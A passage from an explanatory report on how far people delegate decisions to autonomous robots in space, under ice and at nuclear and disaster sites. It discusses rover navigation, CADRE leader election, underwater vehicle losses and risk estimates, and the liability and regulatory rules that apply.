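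The ground team halted the program at 4:10 p.m., about nine hours after noticing the problem. JPL's figure of 29 hours for this first run therefore includes about nine when the executive was blocked. The spacecraft remained healthy, but a nine-hour stall during a landing could have lost it. Three days later, Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for another six hours and achieved its remaining objectives. The team had written a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because it needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

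### How Perseverance picks a path

Perseverance's human drivers normally sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover can find its own way between them with software called ENav. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), an article about the mission team's paper on ENav, describes roughly these steps:

1. The rover photographs the ground ahead.
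2. ENav considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness.
3. It runs a demanding collision check on only a handful of the best-ranked paths, and chooses a safe one.

The order matters because the rover's computer is only about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s. On easy ground, the rover can plan the next stretch of its route while driving, whereas earlier rovers had to stop first.

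By 28 October 2024, its 1,312th Martian day, Perseverance had done about 90% of its driving autonomously, compared with about 6.2% for the older rover Curiosity. Better software and tougher wheels both contribute to the difference. Small, sharp rocks made holes in Curiosity's wheels early in the mission, and its navigation software did not avoid them. A mission engineer told The Robot Report that Curiosity could not use automatic navigation because of this wear. Perseverance's operators can let it choose its own path with less risk of wheel damage.

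The 90% figure covers only the driving; people still choose the destination and plan each day's work. They also handed over the driving gradually, keeping close control of navigation for the first 64 Martian days. They can review what the rover did afterwards, using an animation that NASA says shows the paths the rover considered and helps the drivers understand why it chose one over another. There is no such list of rejected options for a hexapod whose gait formed by itself.

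The further the Perseverance rover drives autonomously, the less certain its estimate of its position becomes. According to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*, this uncertainty had limited its longest autonomous drive to 699.9 metres over three days. Better obstacle avoidance would not remove this limit, because a rover with a wrong position estimate could avoid every rock it detects and still enter an area that its drivers had ruled out from orbital images. A newer system lets Perseverance determine its own location, which should allow longer drives.

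### Routes from a generative model

JPL used Anthropic's Claude models to plan the Perseverance rover's routes for drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, a task human drivers normally do. The models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

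The model proposed a route and people made the final decision, so JPL did not delegate the choice of route in the sense used here. The model ran on Earth before the drive began, which gave the engineers time to check the route. It is harder to establish why a large network chose a route than why ENav did, but people can inspect the route itself because it is a list of points. A learned planner is therefore easier to accept before a drive than during one.

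The virtual rover tested whether the commands suited the flight software, not whether the route was good. Two successful drives add little statistical evidence, since on their own they rule out only failure rates above about 78%. The operators had a second safeguard because the rover still evaluated paths itself as it drove.

### How the CADRE rovers share work

CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) is a NASA team of three suitcase-sized lunar rovers and a base station on their lander. They are to map an area called Reiner Gamma during the daylight of one lunar day, or about 14 Earth days. Kanjumba (2026), in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, describes their orders as a single instruction to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground. In practice, people supply rather more than that:

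| Who or what decides | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Operators on Earth | The region to map or the point to reach, the formation, how far the rovers may stray from it, and which rovers take part |
| The leader, one of the four robots | How to divide the region, who goes where, and when each task starts |
| Each rover | Its own path, and whether its temperature and battery allow it to start or continue a task |
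| A timer outside the autonomy software | When all the robots shut down |

In the mapping experiment, the leader divides the unknown ground into as many parts as there are rovers. Within its own part, each rover drives towards the edge of what it has already seen and sends its map to the leader. The leader merges the maps and divides what remains. If one rover stops, the others can carry on.

The second experiment uses radar to look below the surface, and the rovers have to keep set distances from one another. The leader calculates a timed corridor for each rover. The formation holds as long as every rover stays in its corridor. If one cannot, the others must stop while the leader makes a new plan.

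Being leader takes power and produces heat, so the job can move between robots. Albee, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024), in *Lunar Leader*, describe a choice in two stages. The robots first exchange messages with their neighbours until they agree on an "appointer". The appointer then collects a score from each robot,

J = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

where each h is a measure of the robot's condition and the weights α add up to 1. The robot with the lowest score becomes leader. Suppose the measures are how close a robot is to its temperature limit and to its minimum charge, from 0 to 1, with equal weights. A rover at 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.55. One at 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.45 and gets the job, although its battery is lower.

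The robots reconsider their choice of leader every ten seconds but change leader only if conditions have changed considerably. Another robot, the "designated survivor", keeps a copy of the leader's information. If the leader fails, a new one resumes planning after at most ten seconds of idle time. If the radio network splits, each group elects its own leader.

The robots elect the appointer through messages between neighbours, so the election is self-organised. Its outcome is not emergent, because anyone who knows the scores can work out who will lead. The mapping and formation driving are planned. CADRE is not a swarm in this report's sense because it has a central controller, even though that role can pass from one robot to another. Rabideau and colleagues considered letting every robot plan for the whole team from shared information, as NASA's Starling satellites have done in Earth orbit.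 They rejected this for the Moon because rocks and dust can disrupt the radio there, which might leave the robots with different information and conflicting plans.

### What limits CADRE

The rovers work for at most 25 minutes at a time before the timer shuts them down. Around lunar noon they can drive for only a few minutes before their processors exceed 65 °C. Shelton (2025) notes that the rovers use modern commercial parts that were not designed for the Moon. The team therefore bought many spares and tested how the flight parts respond to temperature.

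Messages between the robots can also arrive late. A leader with outdated information may assign a task that would overheat a rover, but the rover can reject it. This safeguard protects individual rovers better than it protects the formation. If a rover fails during a formation drive, it has to notify the leader, which then signals the others to stop. Until that signal arrives, they may keep moving without coordination. Rabideau and colleagues shortened the stop message as far as possible, but suspect that no design could eliminate this problem.

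A permanently broken rover can hold up CADRE's radar experiment because the software waits for every participating rover to be ready. The remaining two can drive in formation only after people on Earth have excluded the third. This leaves people to judge the value of the experiment, since radar data from two rovers may be worth less. Waiting for this decision also means that CADRE handles the loss of a leader faster than the loss of a radar.

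The team tested the software in simulations that covered 22 combinations of task and outcome, such as a late start or a failure. Simplified rovers drove outdoors in areas of up to 22 by 13 metres, and the flight rovers ran for more than nine hours in a clean room. The team never tested the flight rovers driving outdoors, and no test on Earth could fully reproduce the Moon's heat, dust and gravity.

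As of early December 2026, CADRE has not flown. When JPL shipped the rovers in February 2025, the launch window extended into early 2026, according to JPL's *NASA's Mini Rover Team Is Packed for Lunar Journey* (2025). NASA later aimed for the end of 2026, but in October Foust reported in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (2026) that the lander, IM-3, had slipped into 2027. NASA's schedule now lists it for early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). The rovers also depend on a safe landing, and Intuitive Machines' first two landers toppled over.

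### NASA's asteroid swarm

In the early 2000s, NASA researchers proposed a much larger team, the Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm (ANTS). About 1,000 spacecraft, each weighing around a kilogram, would explore the asteroid belt. Most would be workers, each carrying one instrument. Others would lead teams of workers or carry messages between the teams and Earth. When a worker found a promising asteroid, spacecraft with other instruments would join it. The teams would reorganise as members failed.

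ANTS, which NASA never built, would have delegated more than any mission described so far. People would have decided which kinds of asteroid and data mattered, and the swarm of spacecraft would have chosen the individual asteroids. NASA's Earth-observing satellite EO-1 did something similar on a small scale. Its software detected events such as lava flows and floods, and changed the satellite's observation plan in response. Choosing which asteroid or volcano to observe is a choice of action. The swarm would be choosing goals only if it could decide that another kind of object was more worth studying.

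ANTS would also have been far more self-organised than CADRE, with behaviour that depended on interactions between hundreds of spacecraft. Even if each of the 1,000 had only two possible states, the swarm would have about 10³⁰¹ combined states. Researchers at NASA and their collaborators therefore studied formal methods that might predict its behaviour, and concentrated on four:

- Communicating Sequential Processes describes which messages pass between spacecraft and in what order, so it suits errors like Remote Agent's deadlock.
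- A weighted process calculus called WSCCS adds priorities and probabilities. Biologists had already used it to model colonies of insects.
- X-machines combine a spacecraft's current state with a memory of what it has learned.
- Unity Logic expresses how states may change and what must always remain true.

The researchers concluded that no single method could do everything they needed and proposed combining features of all four. For example, a method that can describe messages precisely may be unable to express how likely it is that too many workers will gather at one asteroid. The researchers applied the methods to parts of a concept, so their work showed what a verification method for such a swarm would need, but not that ANTS would have been safe.

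### Who is liable for damage in space

Two treaties cover damage by spacecraft, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972. The Convention makes the "launching state" liable, which means any state that launches an object, arranges for its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One launch can have several launching states, and a victim may claim the full amount from any of them.

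The standard of liability depends on where the damage happens. If a space object harms people or property on the Earth's surface, or an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. The launching state is liable for such damage whether a person or the spacecraft's software selected the manoeuvre.

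If one state's space object damages another's in space or on the Moon, the first state is liable only if it, or people it is responsible for, were at fault. The Convention does not define fault. Suppose a CADRE rover drove into a Japanese lander. The United States would be a launching state, but Japan would have to show that the United States or people it is responsible for were at fault. Japan could argue that operators had set the rover's exploration area too close to the lander, or that engineers had released software with a known defect. If everyone had taken reasonable care and a stop message had arrived late, Japan might receive no compensation. The responsibility gap therefore has a legal counterpart for damage in space, but not for damage on Earth's surface.

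The Outer Space Treaty also makes states responsible for the space activities of their private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The treaty does not specify what supervision requires when a robot is out of contact. A state could sensibly require a company to set limits before launch, keep records and retain a way to stop the robot. Supervision can hardly mean approving every movement, since that would rule out much of what Perseverance does.

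The Convention does not cover damage that a launching state's object does to that state's own nationals. If a CADRE rover hit an American company's equipment near the lander, the company would have to rely on American law and on its contracts for the mission.

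## Robots in the deep sea and at nuclear and disaster sites

Seawater blocks radio, so underwater robots rely on sound, which takes about 1.3 seconds to travel two kilometres. Under thick ice, they may spend more than a day without any contact. Robots at nuclear and disaster sites are usually much closer to their operators, who still steer most of them, but a robot's mistakes there can harm people.

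### Why radio and satellite positioning fail under water

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity, and a conductor weakens the radio waves that pass through it. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) gives a typical conductivity of 4 siemens per metre. At ordinary radio frequencies, the strength of a wave falls to 37% over a distance of

δ = 1 / √(π f μ σ)

where f is the frequency, σ is the conductivity and μ is a magnetic constant (4π × 10⁻⁷). At one megahertz, roughly the frequency of AM radio, this distance is 25 centimetres. Five metres down, the wave has about two billionths of its original strength. Satellite positioning uses frequencies more than a thousand times higher, and its signals fade within a few centimetres. Lower frequencies reach deeper but need larger antennas.

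Sound travels much further. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) puts the range of acoustic links at up to 20 kilometres. Low-frequency sound can reach further still, according to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), but it carries little data. The first two columns below come from that survey, and the third follows from them.

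| Distance | Data rate (bits per second) | Time to send a one-megabyte picture |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | Up to 100,000 | At least 80 seconds |
| 1 to 5 km | About 20,000 | About 7 minutes |
| 5 to 100 km | About 10,000 | About 13 minutes |
| Over 100 km | Up to 1,000 | At least 2.2 hours |

According to the *COST INTERACT Whitepaper on Signal Processing for Communications, Localization, and Intergrated Sensing* (2024), sound in water usually travels no faster than 1,500 metres a second. At that speed, a message takes ten seconds to reach a robot 15 kilometres away. In shallow water, echoes from the surface and the seabed can arrive more than a tenth of a second after the direct signal, late enough to overlap with the next 2,000 bits of a message sent at 20,000 bits a second. Without a cable, an operator can send a distant robot short commands but cannot steer it by live video.

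The robot also has to work out its own position. King (2021), in *Robotic Exploration Beneath the Ice*, explains how it does this by dead reckoning. A gyroscope measures its heading, a sonar measures its speed over the seabed, and the robot adds up its movements from a known starting point. Small errors build up, so a heading error of a tenth of a degree puts the robot about 105 metres to one side of its intended track after 60 kilometres. Under ice, the robot cannot surface to correct its estimate by satellite, as it can in open water.

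### What a robot decides under the ice

King's team at the Australian Maritime College operates nupiri muka, a torpedo-shaped robot about seven metres long. Its sonar scans ahead for the seabed and ice. The robot first tries to pass above or below any obstacle. If it cannot get past, it abandons its course and heads back to its starting position.

People decide almost everything else. The robot first spirals down beneath the ship and waits. It starts its journey under the ice only when the operators send an acoustic command, and if no command arrives, it eventually stops waiting and prepares for recovery. King's rule is that the robot moves to the next stage of a mission only if a person orders it or a fault triggers the change. The operators have therefore delegated some choices of action, such as how to get round a ridge, but not the choice of goals.

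The team also extends the robot's journeys gradually. Where possible, they first send it on a practice run that turns back just before the edge of the ice, so they can find mistakes while they can still recover it. Near Thwaites Glacier in 2020, the robot completed six missions under sea ice, starting with trips of one kilometre and working up to 30.

None of this behaviour is self-organising. A robot that formed new movements when it got stuck, as the simulated hexapod did, might free itself from a crevice in the ice or wedge itself in further, and its operators would probably never find out which had happened.

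### The losses of Autosub2 and Ran

On 16 February 2005, Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost its robot Autosub2 under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, note that only two autonomous underwater vehicles had attempted missions under an ice shelf by then, and that their owners lost both. Autosub2 was on its second such mission. A beacon gave its exact position, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*, but nobody could reach it.

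The inquiry therefore had no wreck to examine. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, concluded that a technical failure had caused the loss and that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely explanations. The inquiry put the probability that the fault arose during manufacture or assembly at 52%, during maintenance at 25%, and during design at 14%. It considered the team's engineering sound but criticised the lack of any formal procedure for assessing reliability and risk as a major weakness in management.

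When Autosub robots aborted a mission in open water, they rose to the surface, where a ship could collect them. Under an ice shelf, the same response presses the robot against the ice, so an abort command could have led to the loss of the robot even if it worked as intended.

The University of Gothenburg lost its robot Ran in early 2024, on an expedition to Thwaites Glacier. Ran had completed several dives under Thwaites itself, but the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration says it was probably still under the nearby Dotson Ice Shelf, the target of its last mission. People had programmed its route in advance. When it did not appear at the meeting point, the team searched with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones, but found nothing. Nobody knows the cause, but the project leader, Anna Wåhlin, suspected that Ran had run into trouble and that something had then prevented it from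 getting out, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*.

Wåhlin also said that experience from more than 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). But by the rule from the section on testing, 40 missions without a loss exclude only risks above about 7% per mission. At 7%, a robot has about an even chance of being lost within its next ten missions. The Gothenburg team recognised the danger, since Wåhlin described a loss under the ice as a likely end for Ran.

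Faults that are only a nuisance in open water can cause the loss of a robot under ice. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* describes how a faulty navigation sensor sent the later robot Autosub3 in the wrong direction in open water in the Celtic Sea. The robot hit the seabed and got caught in an abandoned fishing net. Its emergency beacon gave an approximate position, a ship recovered it some weeks later, and the team had it working again within two months.

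The University of Gothenburg has ordered a replacement, Ran II, for delivery in the winter of 2026/27. It will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", according to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Nobody can advise a robot under the ice, so better decisions in an emergency have to come from its onboard software.

### Estimating the risk before a mission

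After the loss of Autosub2, the National Oceanography Centre planned to send Autosub3 under the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, and the centre's director needed to know how likely it was to come back. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, could not estimate this by counting losses, because Autosub3 had never been lost or been under an ice shelf. But they had a record of its faults, which showed 67 in 42 missions, or one every 32 kilometres on average.

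Their method has four steps:

1. List each fault and how far into its mission the robot was when the fault appeared.
2. Ask experts how likely that fault would be to cause a loss in each of four environments: open water, coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.
3. Combine their answers into one probability for each fault and environment.
4. Calculate how the chance of survival falls with distance.

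The second step accounts for the ice. In 1999, a software error had sent the earlier Autosub1 round and round in an oval in the North Sea. The crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic signal. In a worked example by Griffiths and Trembanis, an expert estimated that this fault had a 0.1% chance of causing the loss of the vehicle in open water and a 70% chance under an ice shelf.

Experts disagreed widely about the probability of a loss under an ice shelf. Their average estimates across all the faults ranged from 7% to 39%. Brito and Griffiths therefore kept separate optimistic and pessimistic estimates instead of combining them into one average.

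For the fourth step they used

S(r) = Π (1 − P(eᵢ) / nᵢ)

where S(r) is the chance of surviving r kilometres, and the product covers every fault that appeared within that distance. P(eᵢ) is the probability that fault i causes a loss. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes nᵢ as the number of events still at risk at that distance. For example, if 30 missions had got as far as eight kilometres and one of them developed a fault there with a 60% chance of causing a loss, the chance of survival would be multiplied by 1 − 0.6/30, or 0.98. An ordinary survival estimate counts only actual losses, so it would have put Autosub3's risk at zero.

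The first estimate of the risk of losing the robot was between 53% and 86% for the full set of missions that the scientists wanted, assuming no sea ice. This was far above the director's limit of 20%. Engineers then redesigned a part that had flooded on one mission, and Brito and Griffiths removed that mission's faults from the calculation. They also assumed that the robot would complete ten short missions without a fault, which was a forecast rather than evidence. Both adjustments lowered the estimate.

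The other remedy was to monitor the robot in open water before it went under the ice. Many faults appear early in a mission, and a fault in open water usually means losing a day's work rather than the robot. The team calculated that 43 kilometres of monitoring would bring the risk for these missions within the director's limit.

In January 2009, Autosub3 completed three missions of 60 kilometres each under the glacier. On the next mission, its collision avoidance failed, and it hit the ice 55 kilometres in. It got back to open water with a damaged nose. It had also found a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed on that mission, and the scientists asked for two more missions to study the ridge.

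Brito and Griffiths added the collision to their record, with a 58% chance that such a fault would lead to a loss, and fitted a smooth curve to the results:

S(x) = e^(−(x/3055)^0.5716)

Here x is the distance in kilometres. Because the exponent 0.5716 is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls as a mission goes on. If the robot has survived y kilometres, the risk of losing it in the next x kilometres is 1 − S(x + y)/S(y).

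Suppose the robot travels 100 kilometres under the ice. If it goes under immediately, S(100) is 0.87, so the risk is 13%. If the team first watches it for 48 kilometres in open water, S(48) is 0.911 and S(148) is 0.838, and the risk under the ice is

1 − 0.838 / 0.911 ≈ 8%

For two such missions, it is about 15%. Brito and Griffiths also describe 100 kilometres under the ice and 48 of monitoring, but they give lower figures, about 5% for one mission and 9% for two. The formula gives their figures if the 48 kilometres are part of the 100, which would leave only 52 under the ice. The missions Autosub3 then carried out had total lengths of 157 and 167 kilometres, so the higher figures are probably closer.

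The director authorised both missions, and both succeeded. Their success does not show which estimate was right, because the robot would usually have survived even if the risk of loss was 15%. Both estimates were below the original limit of 20%, although that limit applied to the whole campaign.

More fundamentally, monitoring in open water can reveal a leaking connector or a slipping rudder, but not how the robot will react when it meets a wall of ice, an encounter that almost destroyed it. The fault record of a robot that keeps learning would also go out of date.

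Even so, the method made delegation an explicit decision. The director stated an acceptable risk, the engineers estimated the actual risk, and everyone could see which assumptions connected the two. If the robot had not returned, it would have been clear who had accepted the risk.

### A swarm in the Venice lagoon

Several robots could cover more of the seabed than one, but they would have to share a slow acoustic channel. If 100 robots within a kilometre of one another share 100,000 bits a second equally, each gets 1,000. At longer distances each might get only 100 bits a second, or about a dozen typed characters. Such low data rates favour robots that follow local rules and communicate mainly with their neighbours.

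The European project subCULTron tested a self-organising group of three kinds of robot in the Venice lagoon between 2016 and 2019. More than 100 artificial mussels, each about 40 centimetres long, rested on the bottom and took measurements. They could move only up and down. A few artificial fish swam between them, and five floating "lily pads" supplied power and relayed data to people. Some of the robots used an "electric sense", modelled on that of certain fish, as well as sound.

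When the swarm "decides" that a spot in the lagoon deserves more study, as the European Commission puts it, several mussel robots rise to the surface and a lily-pad robot carries them there. No single robot has to make this choice. But people chose the lagoon, the measurements and what made a spot interesting, so the swarm was choosing actions to pursue a human goal.

IMT Atlantique, one of the partners, reports that the project showed it was feasible to synchronise more than 100 autonomous units in a complex environment. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project had aimed to increase the world-record size of an autonomous underwater swarm almost tenfold. Synchronising so many robots outside a laboratory was a real achievement, but it does not show, as the experiments with the ten beacon-seeking robots did, how often the swarm picked the right spot or how it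 behaved when some of its members failed.

The lagoon also made recovery easier, because a faulty robot mussel could rise to the surface for a boat to collect, whereas no boat could have reached it under an ice shelf.

### Fukushima Daiichi and the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan in March 2011, robots entered buildings where radiation made it dangerous for people to work. People steered these robots and decided where they should go. Thick concrete walls weakened radio signals, so many of the robots trailed a cable. Their record includes both failures and successes:

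| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Unit 2 building | The robot Quince lost its connection when its cable failed, and stayed on the third floor |
| April 2015 | Unit 1 containment vessel | A robot that could change its shape got stuck partway along its route |
| February 2017 | Unit 2 containment vessel | Operators withdrew a cleaning robot when its camera picture darkened, and a week later a second robot got stuck |
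| July 2017 | Unit 3 containment vessel | A small swimming robot filmed what appeared to be melted fuel |
| August to November 2024 | Unit 2 containment vessel | Operators retrieved about 0.7 grams of melted fuel with a telescopic device, after a wrongly assembled pipe and a camera fault had each interrupted the work |

More autonomy would have prevented few of these failures. It would not have protected a camera from radiation or put the pipe sections in the right order. It might have saved Quince if the robot had been able to retrace its path after losing the cable. That would have meant delegating only a narrow task, much like nupiri muka's return to its waiting point.

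The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested far more autonomy in its Subterranean Challenge. In the September 2021 final, teams sent robots into an underground course in Kentucky with tunnels, caves and mock urban spaces. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including heated mannequins representing survivors, and report the location of each to within five metres. Only one person per team could supervise the robots. Radio contact kept dropping out, so the robots had to choose their own routes, build maps and continue without instructions. The supervisor could check what they had found and, when there was a connection, redirect them.

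The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each scored 23 points out of 40, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. This was impressive for robots exploring an unknown place under one person's supervision, but each team still failed to score for 17 objects. A rescue service with the same success rate would miss more than four in ten casualties. The course contained no injured people, so the result is no evidence that such robots can move safely beside them.

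Operators had more reason to make decisions themselves at Fukushima than in the challenge. At Fukushima, a robot that got stuck could block the way for the next one, and operators had time to plan each move. In the challenge, time was short and losing a robot mattered little, so it made sense to let the robots take risks.

### Recent decommissioning work

Nuclear sites in Britain have moved cautiously towards autonomy. At Sellafield in north-west England, operators in 2025 controlled a four-legged Spot robot from outside the site's boundary. This kept them further from the hazard but largely left the decisions with them. Such a robot can balance and place its own feet while a person chooses where it goes.

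At Dounreay in Scotland, operators used Lyra, a tracked robot from the University of Manchester, to survey a contaminated duct about 140 metres long beneath old laboratories. Lyra had few route choices to make in the duct, and the team was more concerned that it might get stuck on rubble. They had a second vehicle with a winch ready to pull it out, and planning this recovery in advance was more useful here than a more capable controller would have been.

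### Different stakes

When a submersible disappears, its owner bears most of the cost. The submersible Ran cost about 38 million Swedish kronor. If a robot of that price has an 8% risk of being lost on each mission, the expected loss is about three million kronor each time, which the owner can weigh against the value of the data. This estimate leaves out the cost of delays and of searching for the robot, and it would be far too low for a robot that worked beside an oil well or a busy shipping lane.

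At a nuclear plant, the possible harm can't be calculated from the price of the robot alone. A robot that walks through a contaminated puddle can carry radioactive material into a clean corridor, and one that stops in a doorway can block a worker's way out. A monitor that detects only obstacles would not prevent these failures, because both can happen without a collision. Operators have to include contamination and blocked exits in the limits that the monitor enforces.

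Rescue robots work near people who cannot get out of the way. Straube and colleagues point out that a robot with a camera can look for victims before people risk their lives in a building that may be empty. Moving rubble is much more dangerous, because a shift that frees one person may crush another. Operators can therefore reasonably let a robot choose its search route well before they let it decide which beam to lift.

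### What a safe stop means in each place

What the trusted backup should do depends on where the robot is.

| Place | A possible safe stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Rise to the surface, or settle on the seabed, and send a position | The robot is too heavy to rise, or a ship hits it at the surface |
| Under an ice shelf | Return to a waiting point near the ship | The position estimate is wrong, or drifting ice has closed the way out |
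| Nuclear plant | Keep hold of any load and stay clear of exits until people can retrieve it | Radiation destroys the electronics while it waits |
| Collapsed building | Stop moving and keep the lights and radio on | The rubble shifts, or the robot blocks the rescuers |

Even the simplest backups can fail. The National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose* describes a trial in the South West Approaches, off Britain, in which a faulty height sensor made Autosub2 plough along the seabed until its nose filled with mud. The vehicle then dropped its emergency weight as designed, but it was still too heavy to surface because its designers had not allowed for the mud.

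In a radioactive area, a robot's electronics keep absorbing radiation even while it waits. Suppose they can withstand a total dose of 1,000 grays, the unit of absorbed radiation, and the robot is in a room where it receives 100 grays an hour. It will last ten hours. If it has already worked for four, the operators have at most six to retrieve it, and less if they want it to drive out under its own power. A sensible rule would make it leave with some of that time in reserve, just as the pipeline robot has to turn back before its battery runs low.

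How a robot can stop safely in a collapsed building depends on what it is touching. A robot that is only inspecting the site can freeze, but if it is holding up a beam, switching off its motors could let the beam fall. A stop command for such a robot should therefore end its movements without releasing its load, and engineers have to design and test this before the robot enters the building.

### Nuclear and maritime rules

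In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out shared principles but does not change any of the three countries' licensing rules. The regulators expect more scrutiny when a failure would be more serious or the system has more autonomy. A robot that picks its own route through an empty store therefore needs less evidence than one that decides when to open a valve. This approach is close to the calculation in the section on delegation, except that the regulators do not let an operator use savings in staff time to justify the risk of a severe accident.

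British regulators had already tried a "regulatory sandbox" for AI and reported on it in 2023. In a sandbox, developers and regulators work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. This can help them find which evidence is missing from a safety case while changes are still easy to make, but taking part does not count as approval.

The law is unusually clear about who is responsible for a nuclear accident. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, the plant's operator must pay for nuclear damage even if nobody was at fault, and victims generally cannot claim from the supplier of a faulty part. The same would apply if the part were a robot. An operator who delegates a decision to a robot remains liable for all nuclear damage, which is a good reason to delegate slowly. Ordinary injuries, such as a wrist broken by a robot's leg, come under general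 liability law.

The International Maritime Organization has developed a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships. It plans a voluntary code in 2026 and a mandatory one from January 2032. The organisation holds that every such ship, however autonomous, must have a human master who is responsible for it, so a shipping company can delegate steering to software but cannot name the software as master. The master need not be on board.

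The code is written for cargo ships on the surface, so it does not cover a submersible research robot like Autosub3, which weighs 3.6 tonnes and carries instruments. The robot's support ship has to follow the ordinary rules of shipping, but much about the dive itself depends on the owner's procedures and the insurer's conditions. The National Oceanography Centre had no formal procedure for deciding when a robot may go under the ice until the loss of Autosub2 prompted one.
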